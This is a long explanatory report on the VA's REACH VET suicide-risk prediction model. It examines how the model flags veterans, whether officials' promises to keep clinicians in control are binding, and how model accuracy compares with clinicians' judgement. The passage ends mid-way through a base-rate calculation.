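# Human oversight commitments in clinical AI decision support and how to make them binding

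## How suicide-risk algorithms are used in care

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient, an estimate of that patient's risk, or a recommendation. One example is an alert that two drugs interact badly. Large American health systems such as the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente have turned to machine learning to estimate how likely each patient is to die by suicide, according to *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*. The aim is to let staff offer help before a crisis.

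Health services that adopt suicide-risk algorithms commonly promise that a clinician will stay in charge. The value of that promise depends on which steps of care the software already carries out and what would happen at the other steps without a person. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health care arm, is a good example because it treats about six million patients a year and has run a suicide-risk model nationally since 2017. Auditors and journalists have also described its procedure in some detail.

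### Three kinds of tool

"AI for suicide prevention" can refer to quite different things, and a promise about one of them may mean little for another.

The oldest kind is the screening questionnaire. At least once a year, VA clinicians give patients the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short set of questions about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and history. A positive answer leads to a longer evaluation. Screening everyone identifies people whom staff would otherwise miss. *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that after Parkland Health, a hospital system in Dallas, began screening every patient in 2015, the share of encounters in which staff identified a suicide risk rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. Repeat visits by the same patients may have inflated some of the counts. But a questionnaire works only if the patient comes in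 and answers candidly. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from VA's suicide prevention office, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the suicidal-thoughts item of a common depression questionnaire.

A risk model computes a risk score from what is already in the health record, so the patient doesn't have to answer any questions. The score is a number that estimates or ranks how likely a patient is to suffer an outcome in a set period. The model can therefore flag someone who has never mentioned suicide to a doctor, or who has never thought of it.

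Of the three, only the chatbot takes over the conversation with the patient. Reports of people using chatbots as therapists have influenced public discussion of the whole field. VA says its own tools never engage veterans directly, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers signal support for using AI to prevent veteran suicides*.

### One veteran's path through REACH VET

VA's risk model is part of Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment (REACH VET). The fullest public account of how the programme runs is *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

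Imagine a veteran who left a VA psychiatric ward three weeks ago, some months after a suicide attempt. Once a month, VHA staff run the model on the records of everyone who has had VHA care in the previous two years. He has no part in this and need not know that it happens. From 2017 to 2025 the model used 61 variables, among them diagnoses, prescriptions, emergency visits, past suicide attempts, age and sex. The method was logistic regression, in which each variable x has a fixed weight b and the software converts the weighted sum into a probability:

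p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The Veterans Health Administration (2017) set out the weights for its suicide-risk model in a slide presentation. A discharge from mental health care in the past month adds 0.61 to the sum, and a suicide attempt in the past six months adds 0.46. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.9, other things being equal. Being male adds another 0.46. A statin prescription subtracts 0.14, but this doesn't mean that statins prevent suicide, because the weights reflect correlations in past data. The VHA stresses in the same slides that the method is valuable for finding people at risk, not for finding risk factors.

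The score covers 30 days according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, but 12 months according to *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*. This difference matters less for our veteran because VA uses the score to rank patients. If he falls in the top 0.1% at his own facility, the software flags him for attention. It flags roughly 6,700 veterans a month nationally. At the seven facilities GAO examined, the lists for June 2021 held between 16 and 46 names. Since the ranking is local, a score that is flagged at one hospital could go unflagged at another whose patients are at higher risk. Staff capacity partly explains the 0.1% threshold. The 2017 slides described it as an initial focus that would widen over time to the top 5%, but *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) still gives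 the threshold as 0.1%.

The veteran's name now appears on an internal dashboard. Every VA medical facility has a REACH VET coordinator, who has one week to find the right clinician, notify that clinician and write a note in the record. The coordinator assigns veterans already in mental health treatment, including this one, to their mental health clinician, and others to primary care or mental health staff. The clinician then has another week to review the record, contact the veteran and document both.

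The review is supposed to cover all of a veteran's care, including care from other departments. When VHA reviewed the charts of top-tier patients, it found possible under-use of psychotherapy and signs of over-reliance on prescribing, with 27% of the patients on four or more medications. So the clinician looks for missed appointments to follow up, treatments not yet offered, and drug combinations to recheck.

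A clinician then calls the veteran, who is free to decline everything offered. Matthew Miller, then VA's executive director of suicide prevention, said in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that these conversations have no script. As he described it, the clinician explains that VA has identified the veteran as at elevated risk, offers resources and asks what would help. The 2017 slides recommended a gentler framing, in which the clinician presents the veteran as someone with complex needs who might benefit from more care. They also warned that some people on the list will have had no suicidal thoughts.

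If he accepts, he and the clinician may draw up a safety plan, a written list of his warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. VHA also screens flagged veterans with the Columbia questionnaire when they come in for care. After a positive screen, a clinician judges whether the immediate risk is high, intermediate or low, without directly using the algorithm's score. A high rating typically leads to a psychiatric admission.

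Staff did not follow all these steps from the start. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, VA's own study of the programme, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) counted the steps staff completed each month. In March 2017 clinicians tried to contact 2,736 of 6,334 flagged veterans, or 43%. By December 2018 they tried to contact 86%, but reached only 4,020 of the 6,624 veterans flagged, or about 61%. McCarthy's later slides show that in September 2021 staff tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of those they tried. The 2021 study associated the programme with fewer documented suicide attempts, but not with fewer deaths.

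### What version 2.0 changed

VA put a new version of the model into use in June 2025. It added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as inputs, after criticism that the first version served women poorly, including in The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024). It also dropped race and ethnicity, although being white had the second-largest weight (0.58) in the 2017 table. During development, VA said it was also considering pregnancy, fibroids, endometriosis and ovarian cysts (Government Executive, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). Later accounts of the finished model do not mention them, so they may not have been included.

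The number of inputs also grew. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model that VA developed using data on more than seven million veterans, with 650 predictors that include facts about the areas where the veterans live. The model uses ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of several models. A clinician who wondered why the old model had flagged a patient could work through a two-column table of weights, but an ensemble with hundreds of inputs has nothing as simple to check.

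### Four decisions

Going from an algorithm's scan to a safety plan involves four decisions: whom to flag, whether to contact them, what to say, and what care to give. A promise to keep a human involved could apply to any of these decisions, and removing the human would have a different effect on each.

Software already decides which individual veterans to flag. People chose the variables and the threshold, but the procedure GAO describes includes no step in which someone checks individual scores before the list is posted or reviews the patients just below the threshold. Human judgement about individual patients comes from outside the programme, when a clinician notices something at an appointment or a patient answers yes to a screening question, and staff place a separate high-risk warning on the chart. The two routes identify largely different people. GAO calculated that about 76% of the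 98,814 veterans whom the model flagged between February 2017 and June 2021 had no such warning beforehand.

Removing the person here would let the list replace those other routes, and the damage would be hard to see. A veteran flagged needlessly gets a phone call, but one whom the software misses gets none. If busy staff begin to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance, he may get less attention than he did before the model existed, and perhaps nobody will call when he skips an appointment. Nobody decided to neglect him, so there is no decision to review or appeal. Most suicides in VA occur outside the flagged tier, which accounts for only 2% to 3% of them, the Harvard researcher Ronald Kessler, who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive. VHA says REACH VET complements its other methods and does not replace them, and unflagged veterans depend heavily on clinics keeping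 to that.

**Whether to make contact.** On a veteran's first flag, VHA requires the clinician to attempt contact. On later flags, the clinician reviews the record and decides whether another call is worthwhile. Software making that decision alone could err by messaging everyone on the list, including a patient who saw his psychiatrist that morning, or by filtering out people who should be called. VHA officials told GAO that the model may mostly identify veterans who already receive the most intensive mental health care, and they proposed a pilot that would aim outreach at those drifting away from treatment. The idea is sensible, but if software applied that filter unsupervised, some high-risk veterans would drop off the call list without anyone having looked at their records.

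Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to engage veterans who do not respond. An automated system has the advantage that it could keep trying indefinitely at almost no cost, but it would miss that a neighbour or a spouse might be the better person to ring.

The clinician now has to tell a veteran, often out of the blue, that a statistical model has placed him among the patients most likely to die by suicide, and then respond to whatever he says. Removing the clinician from this conversation means using a form letter, an automated text or a chatbot instead. A clinician can choose between Miller's direct wording and the softer language of the 2017 slides on hearing the veteran's voice, but someone who writes a message in advance has to choose one wording for everybody.

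**What care to give.** A flag does not include a diagnosis, so someone has to read the chart to work out what the patient needs. An official at one VA facility told GAO that the model had flagged newly diagnosed cancer patients because they were using so much hospital care. The official said the programme could help these veterans most, because they were not seeing anyone about their mental health. They may need support with their cancer diagnosis, while a patient who has just left a psychiatric ward may need a safety plan and a change of medication. Without this review, the score or some later program would determine the treatment, including hospital admission. Members of Congress had this possibility most in mind when they questioned VA officials in September 2025.

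### In the loop and on the loop

In an automated process, a human is "in the loop" when no case proceeds until a person has acted on it, and "on the loop" when the system proceeds by default while a person monitors it and can intervene.

When REACH VET first flags a veteran, a human is in the loop. The software produces a name, a coordinator passes it to a clinician, and nothing reaches the veteran until the clinician calls. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* quotes Evan Carey, acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, telling Congress that a human either contacts the veteran or "first reviews the information and decides if outreach is necessary". VA might instead put the human on the loop by programming the dashboard to text every newly flagged veteran at noon on Friday unless a clinician cancelled the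 message.

When the clinician is too busy to act, a veteran gets a message that nobody has considered if the human is on the loop, and gets nothing if the human is in the loop. In suicide prevention, the harm often comes from not acting. The risk that a veteran gets nothing is easy to overlook because keeping a human in the loop is usually the cautious choice for a system that might do something harmful. In March 2017, with a human in the loop, more than half of the flagged veterans had no attempted call.

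Repeat flags fit neither definition well. They made up 72% of the flags GAO counted (252,420 of 351,234), and more than 1,400 veterans had over 20 flags each. The coordinator typically notifies the clinician again about a repeat flag, but by default there is no new call. VHA officials told GAO that the clinician need not document anything unless the veteran's care should change. The absence of a note therefore doesn't show whether the clinician reviewed the record and judged the care adequate or never opened the record.

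## What officials have promised about human involvement

At a hearing on 15 September 2025, Representative Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees VA's technology, asked VA to commit to never using AI, including chatbots, as a substitute for the frontline staff who respond to mental health crises. Evan Carey, one of two VA officials at the hearing, replied that VA did "not currently have any plans that I am aware of" for AI to treat veterans in place of providers (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, official transcript, 2025). He added that he had taken part in many conversations to ensure that this remained the case. Budzinski thanked him and turned to another witness.

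She seemed worried about chatbots built for one purpose, such as home loans, that end up supporting people in a crisis, and she next asked Carol Harris of GAO about them. Harris replied that a repurposed chatbot would produce poor results because its training data would have little to do with the new role. A department could end up using a chatbot this way without planning to, since a veteran who opens a chat window to ask about a mortgage may disclose that he is suicidal, and the software will reply.

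Carey's answer was also narrower than the question. Budzinski asked about crisis responders, but Carey spoke of "providers" and "treatment". The staff who answer calls, texts and online chats at the Veterans Crisis Line may not count as providers, and VA may not count a crisis call as treatment. A promise worded this way could leave out many of the staff she had asked about, though Carey was speaking without preparation and may not have intended the difference.

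He had been firmer a moment earlier about current practice, saying that VA clinicians "are in control of the care that veterans receive". But the exact wording of his account of what follows a flag is uncertain. The transcript has "where it first reviews the information", while Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* has "or first reviews". The press version is probably right, since the transcript also renders "quartiles" as "core tiles".

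### Four kinds of statement

An official can answer a request for a promise in four ways that sound much alike.

- A description of present practice is true or false on the day. VA could change the practice the next morning without making the description false.
- A report of present plans covers what the organisation intends, so far as the speaker knows.
- A policy is a standing rule that an organisation adopts for its own staff. It applies to people who were not in the room and lasts until someone with authority changes it.
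- An undertaking about the future is a promise to do something, or not to do it, so that acting otherwise later would be a breach.

Carey's remark about clinicians being in control describes present practice. His answer to Budzinski describes present plans, and he qualified it with "currently" and "that I am aware of". The conversations he mentioned are some evidence that people inside VA want to keep humans in these jobs, but he did not point to any rule that resulted from them.

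VA's press office has made similar statements. Pete Kasperowicz, the press secretary, told Military.com for its article *Lawmakers to VA* that VA uses AI as a supplementary tool to support therapists and other staff, "not replace them". That describes present practice. The plans he reported were for more AI, with enhanced predictive models and new tools for care providers. VA's claim in Government Executive that its tools never engage veterans directly is about what the current tools are for, so even "never" may describe only the present.

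VA has policies on human involvement, including VHA's requirement that a clinician try to contact a veteran after a first flag. That requirement is stronger than anything Carey said because staff have to follow it, but it covers only one step of one programme, and VHA can rewrite it.

At the September hearing, VA also promised to publish the results of its reviews of AI tools. Charles Worthington, its chief technology officer and chief AI officer, said they would appear in VA's annual inventory, with the next update due in December 2025. Anyone could check in January whether VA had done so. His written statement contained no comparable promise about keeping humans involved in crisis care.

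Listeners tend to take officials' statements as firmer commitments than they are. Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, closed the hearing by thanking VA for "stipulating" that it was not trying to replace practitioners with AI. In court, a stipulation is an agreement that settles a point between the parties, and neither side can simply drop it later. Carey had made no such agreement. The Government Executive headline also overstated his position, using "always" when he had described only current practice.

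### What sworn testimony binds

Barrett had put all the witnesses under oath, but this only obliged Carey to tell the truth as he understood it. Under federal law, a witness commits perjury by wilfully stating something material that he does not believe to be true. If VA had been preparing a chatbot to replace crisis staff that September and Carey knew about it, his answer could have exposed him to prosecution. If the planning began in October, or if another office was already working on it without his knowledge, his answer was still truthful.

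This duty requires the witness to be honest when he testifies. It doesn't oblige the department to keep doing what he described. Testimony is not a regulation or a contract, and by itself it gives a veteran no grounds to sue.

Carey could not have changed this by saying yes, because he was the acting director of an institute within VHA's Digital Health Office and the Secretary of Veterans Affairs could have overruled him at any time. His caution was defensible. A "never" from an official without the authority to guarantee it would have sounded better but provided little more protection.

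Testimony has political force because Congress can recall officials, withhold money or pass a law. A dispute over VA's electronic health record is an example, although it involves a company rather than an agency. The chief executive of Oracle, which supplies the record system, had assured Congress that the company would not raise costs. Will (2026) reported in *House committee votes to subpoena Oracle after fiery hearing* that the contract's ceiling went up four years later and the House committee voted to subpoena the company. According to FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors*, the increase was $17 billion on a $10 billion contract, and the vote was unanimous. Oracle's co-chief executive appeared in November 2026 and defended the increase, citing a wider scope and pandemic delays, among other reasons. The committee obtained a public explanation, but the earlier assurance had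 not prevented the increase.

Members of the minority party have less power to hold VA to its assurances. At the September 2025 hearing, Budzinski complained that VA had not answered a June letter from Mark Takano, the full committee's senior Democrat, about staff access to veterans' data. Takano now expects to chair the committee in the next Congress. The strength of an assurance to Congress can therefore depend on which party holds the majority when VA breaks it.

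### Six questions to ask of any commitment

A commitment is binding when someone other than its maker can establish a breach and obtain a remedy. The table applies six questions to Budzinski's request and Carey's reply to show how far each is from being binding.

| Question | Budzinski's request | Carey's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | VA | Nobody: he reported what he knew |
| To whom do they owe it? | Budzinski, who asked VA to "commit for me" | Nobody: the subcommittee received information |
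| What act does it forbid or require? | Using AI as a substitute for frontline crisis staff | None |
| How long does it last? | Forever | It describes 15 September 2025 |
| What exceptions does it allow? | None | None needed, since it forbids nothing |
| What remedy follows a breach? | None stated | None |

Budzinski's request also had gaps. She named no remedy, so even if the Secretary had clearly agreed, veterans would have had to rely on Congress to object if VA broke its promise. She also didn't ask VA to accept any obligation to veterans in crisis, who had the most at stake.

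The word "substitute" would also have caused arguments. Suppose that a chatbot talks to crisis line callers when every responder is busy. VA could say that the chatbot supplements the staff, because each caller eventually reaches a person. A critic could say that it replaced the staff when callers most needed a person. Or suppose that VA leaves vacancies unfilled as the chatbot takes more of the traffic. No responder loses a job, but fewer veterans speak to a person. A usable commitment would have to specify which of these arrangements it forbids.

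There is also a case against promising "never", because a permanent ban would apply even if good trials later showed that an automated tool helped people the crisis line could not reach. Barrett said in his opening statement that veterans should not be guinea pigs for untested technology, but should not be denied the benefits of safe and proven innovations either. This is a reason to add an exception or a review date, not to go without a commitment.

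### What veterans' and medical groups want

Groups representing veterans and clinicians broadly agree with Budzinski, with varying precision. An American Legion official told Nextgov/FCW that the organisation's members are largely hesitant about AI and would not be comfortable with removing the human element from mental health care. That statement does not specify what VA should be forbidden to do.

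Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the same outlet that a person whom software identifies as at risk should be able to see a caring and effective clinician or team, who then work to reduce the risk. She also wanted people involved in improving the model. She compared the tools to cardiology, where doctors look for heightened risk and then try to prevent the heart attack. Her comparison implies that prediction is worthwhile only if treatment follows, so a service that kept its algorithm but ran short of clinicians would fall short of her standard even if it never deployed a chatbot.

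The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, has made the most specific demands. It sent letters on 22 April 2026 to the leaders of three congressional caucuses on AI and digital health, according to Medical Economics. Pennic (2026), in *The AI Therapy Crisis*, lists what it wants from mental health chatbots:

- They should disclose that they are not human and never pose as licensed clinicians.
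- Their developers should build in crisis detection that refers the user to human help immediately.
- Developers should monitor safety continuously and report adverse events.
- Chatbots should carry no advertising, and should collect limited data with the user's explicit consent.

The AMA also asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. According to Healthcare Dive, the Food and Drug Administration would review those that do as medical devices, so a chatbot could still treat patients after passing review. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that such tools must complement clinical care and not replace it, but the legal rule he proposes is more permissive than the "never" that Budzinski wanted from VA. Its advantage is that Congress would enact it and an agency would apply it. It would do little about REACH VET, because the AMA's safeguards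 regulate conversations with patients and REACH VET has none.

Meanwhile Congress has been urging VA to make more use of prediction. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees, which draft VA's funding bills, each published a report with their 2026 bill. The Senate committee encouraged VA to use predictive analytics and machine learning "more broadly across the system", according to Government Executive. The House committee suggested analysing a veteran's contacts with all government services in real time to allow "decisive actions to be taken", but did not specify who would take them. Both bills were out of committee by 17 July 2025, two months before Budzinski asked for her promise, according to dates in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Military Construction Appropriations*. The committees' reports do not have the force of law, but agencies depend on these committees for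 funding.

VA can flag more patients and still involve a person in every case if it has enough staff. In its 2017 slides, VHA envisaged a 5% threshold, which would raise the number of flags from about 6,700 a month to about 335,000, many of them repeats. Roughly $698 million of the 2026 funding goes to suicide prevention outreach, and some of that could pay for clinicians to make calls. Without many more clinicians, flagging more patients would put VA under pressure to automate the contact as well as the prediction, or to leave most of the list uncalled.

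### The same assurance on disability claims

VA faced this problem in its benefits system. On 13 July 2026, the same House subcommittee held a hearing on disability claims (date from Thomas's 2026 GAO testimony, *VA Disability Benefits*). Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, and that AI and automation support human decisions without replacing them. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports both his assurance and the objections to it.

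Orifici's statement also describes present practice, but it is more precise than Carey's because it names an act (deciding a claim) and covers every case. How much it assures veterans depends on what the employee sees before deciding, since a person can make the final decision on every claim while relying on software for most of the facts. A tool called Automated Decision Support retrieves a veteran's records and summarises the medical evidence. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, said it can check whether someone in the Navy served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which affects eligibility. The employee then sees a screen showing that the requirement has been met, according to Government Executive (2026).

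Budzinski objected that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said that automation could not make up for the missing staff and that the tools often produced incorrect information. She also said examiners had come to feel like unpaid software testers, while VA punished them for missing production targets. In its statement for the hearing, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE, 2026), a union that represents VA staff, wrote that automation had marked claims as ready for a decision when they were not, and had supplied information about conditions the veteran was not claiming. In the union's view, staff would have worked faster by reading the claims themselves.

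Even with half as many examiners after the cuts, VA could keep Orifici's assurance by having a trained employee decide every claim, but the employee would have less time for each. The assurance sets no minimum for how carefully employees must review claims, so it could protect veterans less without VA breaking it.

VA replies that the software saves time. If a tool finds the records, examiners can spend longer weighing them, and VA may need fewer examiners. The department's figures give this some support. MeriTalk reports that VA completed a record three million claims in fiscal year 2025 and that average processing time had fallen from 141.5 days to 80.7 since the start of the second Trump administration. VA put its accuracy at 94.02%.

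Other VA data suggest the opposite. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, examined appeal outcomes for an investigation that KSL published in November 2026 as *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*. VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, before it introduced the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. A larger number of claims could explain some of that rise, but volume alone does not explain why reviewers have also been sending back a growing share of decisions. VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and The Beam shows only that errors and automation increased over the same years. The figures do show that human deciders did not prevent a large increase in errors.

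The staffing objection applies to hospitals as well. ProPublica found that VA's medical center in East Orange, New Jersey, and its affiliated facilities lost nearly a tenth of their staff over the administration's first year and a half. VA denies harming care and says it eliminated unneeded positions. ProPublica's cases concern surgery and cancer treatment, so they do not show that suicide prevention teams have shrunk, but they illustrate why Carey's statement that clinicians are in control would need an accompanying staffing figure.

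Barrett had accepted VA's word in September, but in July he called for quality assurance policies to ensure that a human always decides when VA uses AI and automation on claims. Such policies would remain in force after the official who testified left, though VA would still write and amend them.

Veterans with a disability claim already have a stronger protection, which doesn't depend on either hearing. The Beam reports that VA refused Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine, compensation for most of his conditions. After his attorney requested a higher-level review, VA admitted errors in collecting his medical evidence, which meant it had failed in its legal duty to help him prepare his claim. Leger eventually received monthly payments for some of the conditions VA had rejected. A veteran whom REACH VET never flags, or whom nobody calls after a repeat flag, has no decision letter to send back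 for review.

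## Whether a risk score can replace clinical judgement

The argument for letting a risk score replace a clinician's judgement has three steps:

1. Statistical models rank patients by suicide risk better than clinicians do.
2. A better ranking produces better decisions.
3. The score should therefore decide who gets care, and what kind.

VA officials reject the conclusion. But a health service that accepted the first two claims would struggle to justify letting a clinician overrule the score.

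### Who ranks patients better

Researchers usually compare rankings using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who later attempted suicide was rated higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study of 89,957 patients by researchers at Mass General Hospital in Boston. Clinicians at 12 hospitals had interviewed these patients using a standard protocol and rated each one's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then looked for emergency visits with a recorded suicide attempt over the next 90 days, and tested whether a machine-learning model could have ranked the patients by risk better than the clinicians had.

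| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Clinicians did worst in emergency departments, where attempts were most common. There, they would have ranked the right patient as higher risk in about 60 pairs out of 100, and the model would have done so in about 76, which is a large difference.

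However, the model depended on those same interviews, because its inputs were 87 items that clinicians had recorded in them. It replaced only the last step, in which a clinician sums up everything a patient has disclosed in a single word.

Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers measured it. Clinicians had only four ratings to choose from, so they produced many ties, while a model's scores rarely tie. Clinicians may hospitalise patients they rate as high risk, and if that prevents an attempt, the sound rating is counted as a mistake.

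In *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* (2014), a model using medical records also outperformed clinicians, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.79. The clinicians' AUC was 0.55 to 0.59, depending on the period. VA clinicians' ratings also predict suicide only modestly. In *Suicide risk evaluations and suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (2025), patients whom clinicians placed at high long-term risk died by suicide over the next year at 1.74 times the rate of those placed at low risk. Most of these patients had presumably already screened positive, which makes them harder to tell apart. The answers most closely linked to suicide concerned suicidal thoughts, access to a gun and preparations for an attempt, and staff mostly learn about these by asking.

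Models therefore seem to beat a clinician's overall impression, but they do less well against a short list of direct questions. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) covers 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where nurses asked patients the Columbia questions while a model silently computed a score from each patient's history. For suicide attempts within 30 days, the questionnaire had an AUC of 0.82 and the model 0.73. Combining the two raised the AUC to between 0.87 and 0.89, depending on the method.

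The comparison favoured the questionnaire a little, since the researchers fitted its weights to this group of patients and left the older model unchanged. The method with the highest AUC combined the two, using the questionnaire's result for patients who reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour and the model's result for patients who reported none. The questionnaire predicted best over the first week and less well over six months, while the model improved slightly. It makes sense that combining them helped, because a patient's answers describe how he feels now and his medical record covers a longer period.

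*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records* covers 1,818 emergency patients. According to the abstract, the AUC for predicting attempts within six months was 0.60 for clinicians' assessments, 0.65 for health records and 0.77 for patients' answers to a questionnaire. Adding the other sources to the patients' answers raised the AUC only to 0.79.

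*Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025) compared in-person screening in children's emergency care with an algorithm that flagged the same share of patients, 8.1%. The algorithm caught 51% of the children who went on to attempt suicide, compared with 37% for screening. Screening still found 55 young people whom the algorithm missed, while the algorithm found 125 whom screening missed. A hospital that dropped screening because the algorithm was better would have missed those 55.

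### Better than a clinician, but still not accurate

A model can rank patients by risk better than a doctor does and still rank them badly. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. For death by suicide, the AUC in studies of whole groups of patients was 0.69. The models flagged 45% of the people who later died (sensitivity) and left unflagged 95% of those who didn't (specificity). The researchers concluded that these models do no better than the risk scales hospitals have used for decades and are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing whom to treat.

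The underlying research was also poor. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Some had selected one group of people who had harmed themselves and another who had not, a design that tends to overstate a model's accuracy. For self-harm, these studies had a pooled AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 in studies that did not select patients this way.

This doesn't overturn the Boston result, because Spittal and colleagues did not compare models with clinicians on the same patients. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which clinicians identified only 31% of the people who later harmed themselves, with a specificity of 85%. Those clinicians missed more people and raised more false alarms than the pooled models did, although the patients were different.

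An AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* tested the Vanderbilt model on live data and reported an AUC of 0.84 across the whole health system but 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients. A clinician on a psychiatric ward needs help telling which psychiatric patients are at higher risk, which is harder than telling a psychiatric patient from someone who came in for a knee operation. On that harder task, the model was little better than the emergency clinicians in Boston.

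### Whether REACH VET ranked women fairly

A model can perform well on average and still rank one group badly. In March 2024, Disabled American Veterans warned that REACH VET used retired servicemen as its baseline, according to Government Executive. In May, The Markup published an investigation by the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues. It reported that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and violence by a partner. The suicide rate among female veterans had just risen by 24% in a year, four times the increase among men.

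Matthew Miller, then VA's head of suicide prevention, defended the model to the Fuller Project. He said VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. He also said that divorce and bereavement predicted suicide among men but not among women.

Miller may have been right about the statistics, but that doesn't resolve the whole complaint. Men make up most of VA's patients and most of its suicides, so a variable that matters mainly for women may add little to the model's overall accuracy. As a result, the list can include few women, which need not be an error, since male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate. Separately, the list can include the wrong women. Adding points for being male doesn't change how women rank against each other, but leaving out a risk that only some women face can put them in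 the wrong order.

The weight for being male equalled the weight for a suicide attempt in the past six months. A woman who had recently attempted suicide therefore scored the same as an otherwise identical man who had not, and lower than him if they were both divorced or widowed.

Later research supports the critics on the importance of sexual trauma. I.M. Matters (2025) reports on a study of about five million VA patients aged 50 or over. By age 90, an estimated 18.7% of men who had reported military sexual trauma had attempted suicide, compared with 6.3% of other men. For women the figures were 8.7% and 2.9%, so the risk was about three times as high in both sexes. Because VA has far more male patients, the study's percentages imply more male survivors than female ones, roughly 62,000 and 48,000. Leaving out the variable may therefore have caused the model to misrank many men as well. The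 variable might still have added little, because survivors may already have had the diagnoses and past attempts that the model did count.

Publishing accuracy figures for each sex would settle this. The Vanderbilt researchers did so, and reported that staff would need to screen 256 men, or 323 women, to find one who went on to attempt suicide. VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged and said it would release the data only in response to a freedom of information request.

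Army Times' *Senator seeks to overhaul VA suicide prevention algorithm favoring men* (2024) reports that a bill from Senator Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, would have given VA 60 days to add sexual trauma and partner violence to the model. VA has since added both in version 2.0. But a law that requires a variable doesn't control its weight, which comes from the data and could be close to zero, so the list of inputs can't show whether the model now ranks women's risk accurately.

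A clinician who learns that a patient's partner beat her last month can act on it whether or not the model has a variable for it. This weakens the case for replacing clinical judgement with a risk score, even if the score's average AUC improves.

### From a ranking to a decision

Even if a model ranked every group of patients better than clinicians do, the better ranking might not produce better decisions, because suicide is rare.

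Suppose a health service has 5 million patients, of whom 2,000 die by suicide in a year, so the average risk is 0.04%. The service flags the 5,000 patients with the highest scores, and their risk is 30 times the average. These round numbers are invented but resemble REACH VET's.

The 5,000 flagged patients have a 1.2% risk of death, 30 times the average, so 60 of them die. The other 4,940 would have survived without help. This 1.2% is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome. The 60 are only 3% of the 2,000 deaths, and the other 1,940 people who die were not flagged.

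Both results come from simple multiplication:

positive predictive value = relative risk × average risk = 30 × 0.04% = 1.2%

share of deaths on the list = relative risk × share of patients flagged = 30 × 0.1% = 3%

A score can have a high AUC and still produce these figures. The AUC measures how often the score ranks a patient who died above one who survived, but this health service has 2,499 survivors for every death. With so many survivors, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

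Flagging more people catches more of the deaths but makes each flag mean less. If the service used a model with the accuracy that Spittal and colleagues found for suicide (45% sensitivity and 95% specificity), it would flag about one patient in 20:

| | Flagging the top 0.1% | Flagging about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 5,000 | 250,800 |
| Flagged patients who die | 60 | 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.2% | 0.36% |
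| Share of all deaths | 3% | 45% |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 1,940 | 1,100 |

The same model can look much better in another population. With sensitivity s, specificity c and average risk r, the positive predictive value is:

s × r / [s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)]

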